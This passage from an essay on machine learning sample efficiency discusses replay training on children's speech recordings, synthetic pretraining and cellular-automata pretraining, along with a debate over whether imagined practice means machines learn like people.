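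An agent can also learn from less data by revisiting old experience. The clearest test of this with human-like data is *The Richness of Experience*, by Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues at Princeton (2026). They recorded 15 families for 12 to 14 hours a day over a child's first 1,000 days. They then trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight children, which came to 6 to 27 million words per child.

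Each model started with random parameters. One part learned to divide speech into short units of sound, and another learned to predict the next unit. The model received the speech in the order the child had heard it. At the end of each day, it replayed a sample of earlier speech, with more from recent days.

The model for a child the researchers call Coral learned almost nothing from one pass through the speech and still did poorly after five. With 25 to 30 passes, it learned nearly all of a standard list of 649 early words by 24 months, about the pace the researchers estimate for Coral. It also developed sound units that matched 38 of the 39 speech sounds in English. When trained on only 30% of the recordings, it learned 80 of the listed words, and on 10% it learned none.

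So a learner built from fairly standard parts can acquire thousands of words from the amount of speech one child hears. But "learning a word" here means learning to predict its sound, without learning what it refers to. The model was also trained on clean artificial speech that the researchers generated from transcripts, without the noise of a real home. The researchers adjusted the amount of replay and the speed of learning for each child, so the close match to each child's progress is less impressive than it looks. The finding that Coral's model failed without replay doesn't depend on that match.

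In the earlier study that used a baby's head camera, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, a model did learn to connect words with things, from only 61 hours of recordings. Neither study explains how a child goes on to hold a conversation, but both make it less likely that the first steps in learning language require an unusual method.

Training with replay takes more computation than a single pass through the speech, roughly 25 to 30 times as much for 25 to 30 exposures.

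Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to predict words within a document, but not how two articles on the same subject are related. In 2025, Yang and colleagues introduced synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which uses computation to find such connections. They paired similar documents and trained a model to write one document of each pair from the other. They then used the model to produce new documents and mixed these with the originals. The new text keeps the subject but may change the angle or style.

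The tests used models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The method improved question answering by up to about 60% as much as having 20 times as much original text did. If each doubling of the data adds the same improvement, that is equivalent to having 20^0.6, or about six, times as much text. The final training run processed the same number of tokens as the run that repeated the data. The extra computation went into finding the pairs, training the writing model and generating the new documents.

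Some methods save both data and computation. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) begins by training a model on patterns that contain no language. The patterns come from cellular automata, which are grids where each cell changes according to a rule about its neighbours. The researchers generated many grids with different rules and trained the model to predict how each would develop, which required it to infer the hidden rule from the grid's earlier states.

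After training on about 160 million tokens of these grids, the model learned ordinary text, maths or code 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. It therefore needed 29–38% less training to reach a given level, not counting the small amount of training on the grids. Starting with the grids even worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Resetting the parts of the network that relate different pieces of the input to each other removed most of the benefit. The model seems to have learned a general ability to infer rules, which is useful for learning language.

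Knoche expects savings like this to become harder to find, so that developers increasingly have to use extra computation in place of data. Solomonoff induction is the extreme case, because it needs very little data but unlimited computation. The exchange is worthwhile when the computation costs less than the data it replaces. If a real trial costs $10,000 and an imagined one costs $1, replacing one real trial with 1,000 imagined ones saves $9,000. Spending the same $1,000 to replace a web page would waste money, because the page costs almost nothing.

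### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes doesn't think these methods make machines sample-efficient in the way people are. He asks us to suppose that AlphaZero, which trained on 40 million games against itself, needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and played the rest in imagination. He would find this interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important part of how AlphaZero learned.

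A person playing chess in their head pays little attention to anything else, so an hour of imagined practice replaces an hour of other experience, and an estimate of the person's waking hours already includes it. A machine that imagines 50 steps for every real one can get about 100 hours of practice from two hours of play. Counting only the two hours makes the machine's learning seem much more like a person's than it is.

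Replay during sleep might weaken this argument, since it doesn't take up waking time. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) contrasts language models with people, who update and consolidate their memories every day during sleep with little damage to older ones. But Coral's model received up to eight hours of speech a day. To replay eight hours of speech another 24 to 29 times in 12 hours of sleep, a child's brain would have to run through it 16 to 19 times as fast as the child heard it. The brain may replay only selected parts, or learn more from each one. The Princeton experiment shows that replay helps this model, but it can't establish how much replay an infant needs.

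A reader suggested that people might run fast, unconscious simulations during the day as well. Byrnes finds this implausible. If the reader were right, human learning would be more like Dreamer's than it seems, and the difference in total practice would be smaller.

Byrnes accepts that imagined practice is useful when data is scarce and computation is plentiful. A hospital that wants a system to learn from ten real operations has no reason to care how many imagined ones it also trains on, as long as it operates safely. But the imagined operations matter a great deal to someone trying to work out whether the brain has a better algorithm. Methods that save real data therefore support Knoche's claim that machines could learn from little real experience, but they are much weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim that people do so in a different way.

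Fellous and colleagues suggest that a general intelligence may also need a body. Their better, more specific reason is that an agent with a body can choose what to try next and see what happens. A simulated body may be enough for that, as the work on curious robots suggests. Their other reason, that every agent people agree is generally intelligent has a body, is weak because all those agents are also made of living cells.

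### What would show that someone had found a new method

A higher score alone wouldn't show that a new learning method helped, because it could come from more data or a prior that suits the test. Researchers would have to compare learners with the same starting knowledge and the same data, and repeat the comparison with several amounts of data. DonanımHaber reports that Frank's team took a small step of this kind in 2026. The team tried a new type of model on head-camera recordings from babies and found that it learned more about causes and about how objects relate in space and time.

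The shape of the learning curve would be especially informative because it would show whether a new method's data savings grow as the model improves. In the Chinchilla formula, the error due to limited data is B/D^b, where D is the amount of training data. Halving that error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data. With the corrected value of b, about 0.366, that is 6.7 times as much, and halving it six times takes about 87,000 times as much. If a new method raised b to 0.5, each halving would take four times as much data and six halvings would take 4,096 times as much, so the saving would grow with each halving. A method that made each page five times as useful would reduce the data needed by the same factor of five at every level of error.

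Other results would distinguish between the three positions:

- **Byrnes** would have strong support if a system trained on a single graphics card learned many unrelated skills from scratch with about as much experience as a person. *Private Eye* in two hours would be a much easier first test, provided the system had no human recordings or pretraining to rely on.
- **Knoche** would be right if developers combined world models, replay and the other known parts in one large system, and it learned jobs from little real experience at a high cost in computation.
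- **Bouchard's** view would gain support if large, well-funded attempts to combine those parts kept working only in games and other narrow settings.

A language test could be just as informative. Models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters, don't develop robust in-context learning. If a new method produced it from the same amount of text, without help from a larger model, researchers could test the method on other languages and then on tasks without words. If it succeeded on all of them, it would be hard to attribute the results to built-in assumptions that suit only one test.

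Outsiders may not see the first evidence of a new learning method. Sutskever, who left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, didn't share his ideas about human learning with Patel. If Byrnes is right about how much computation is needed, a small team could test such an idea without building a data centre, and might go from unimpressive results to a very capable system within months.
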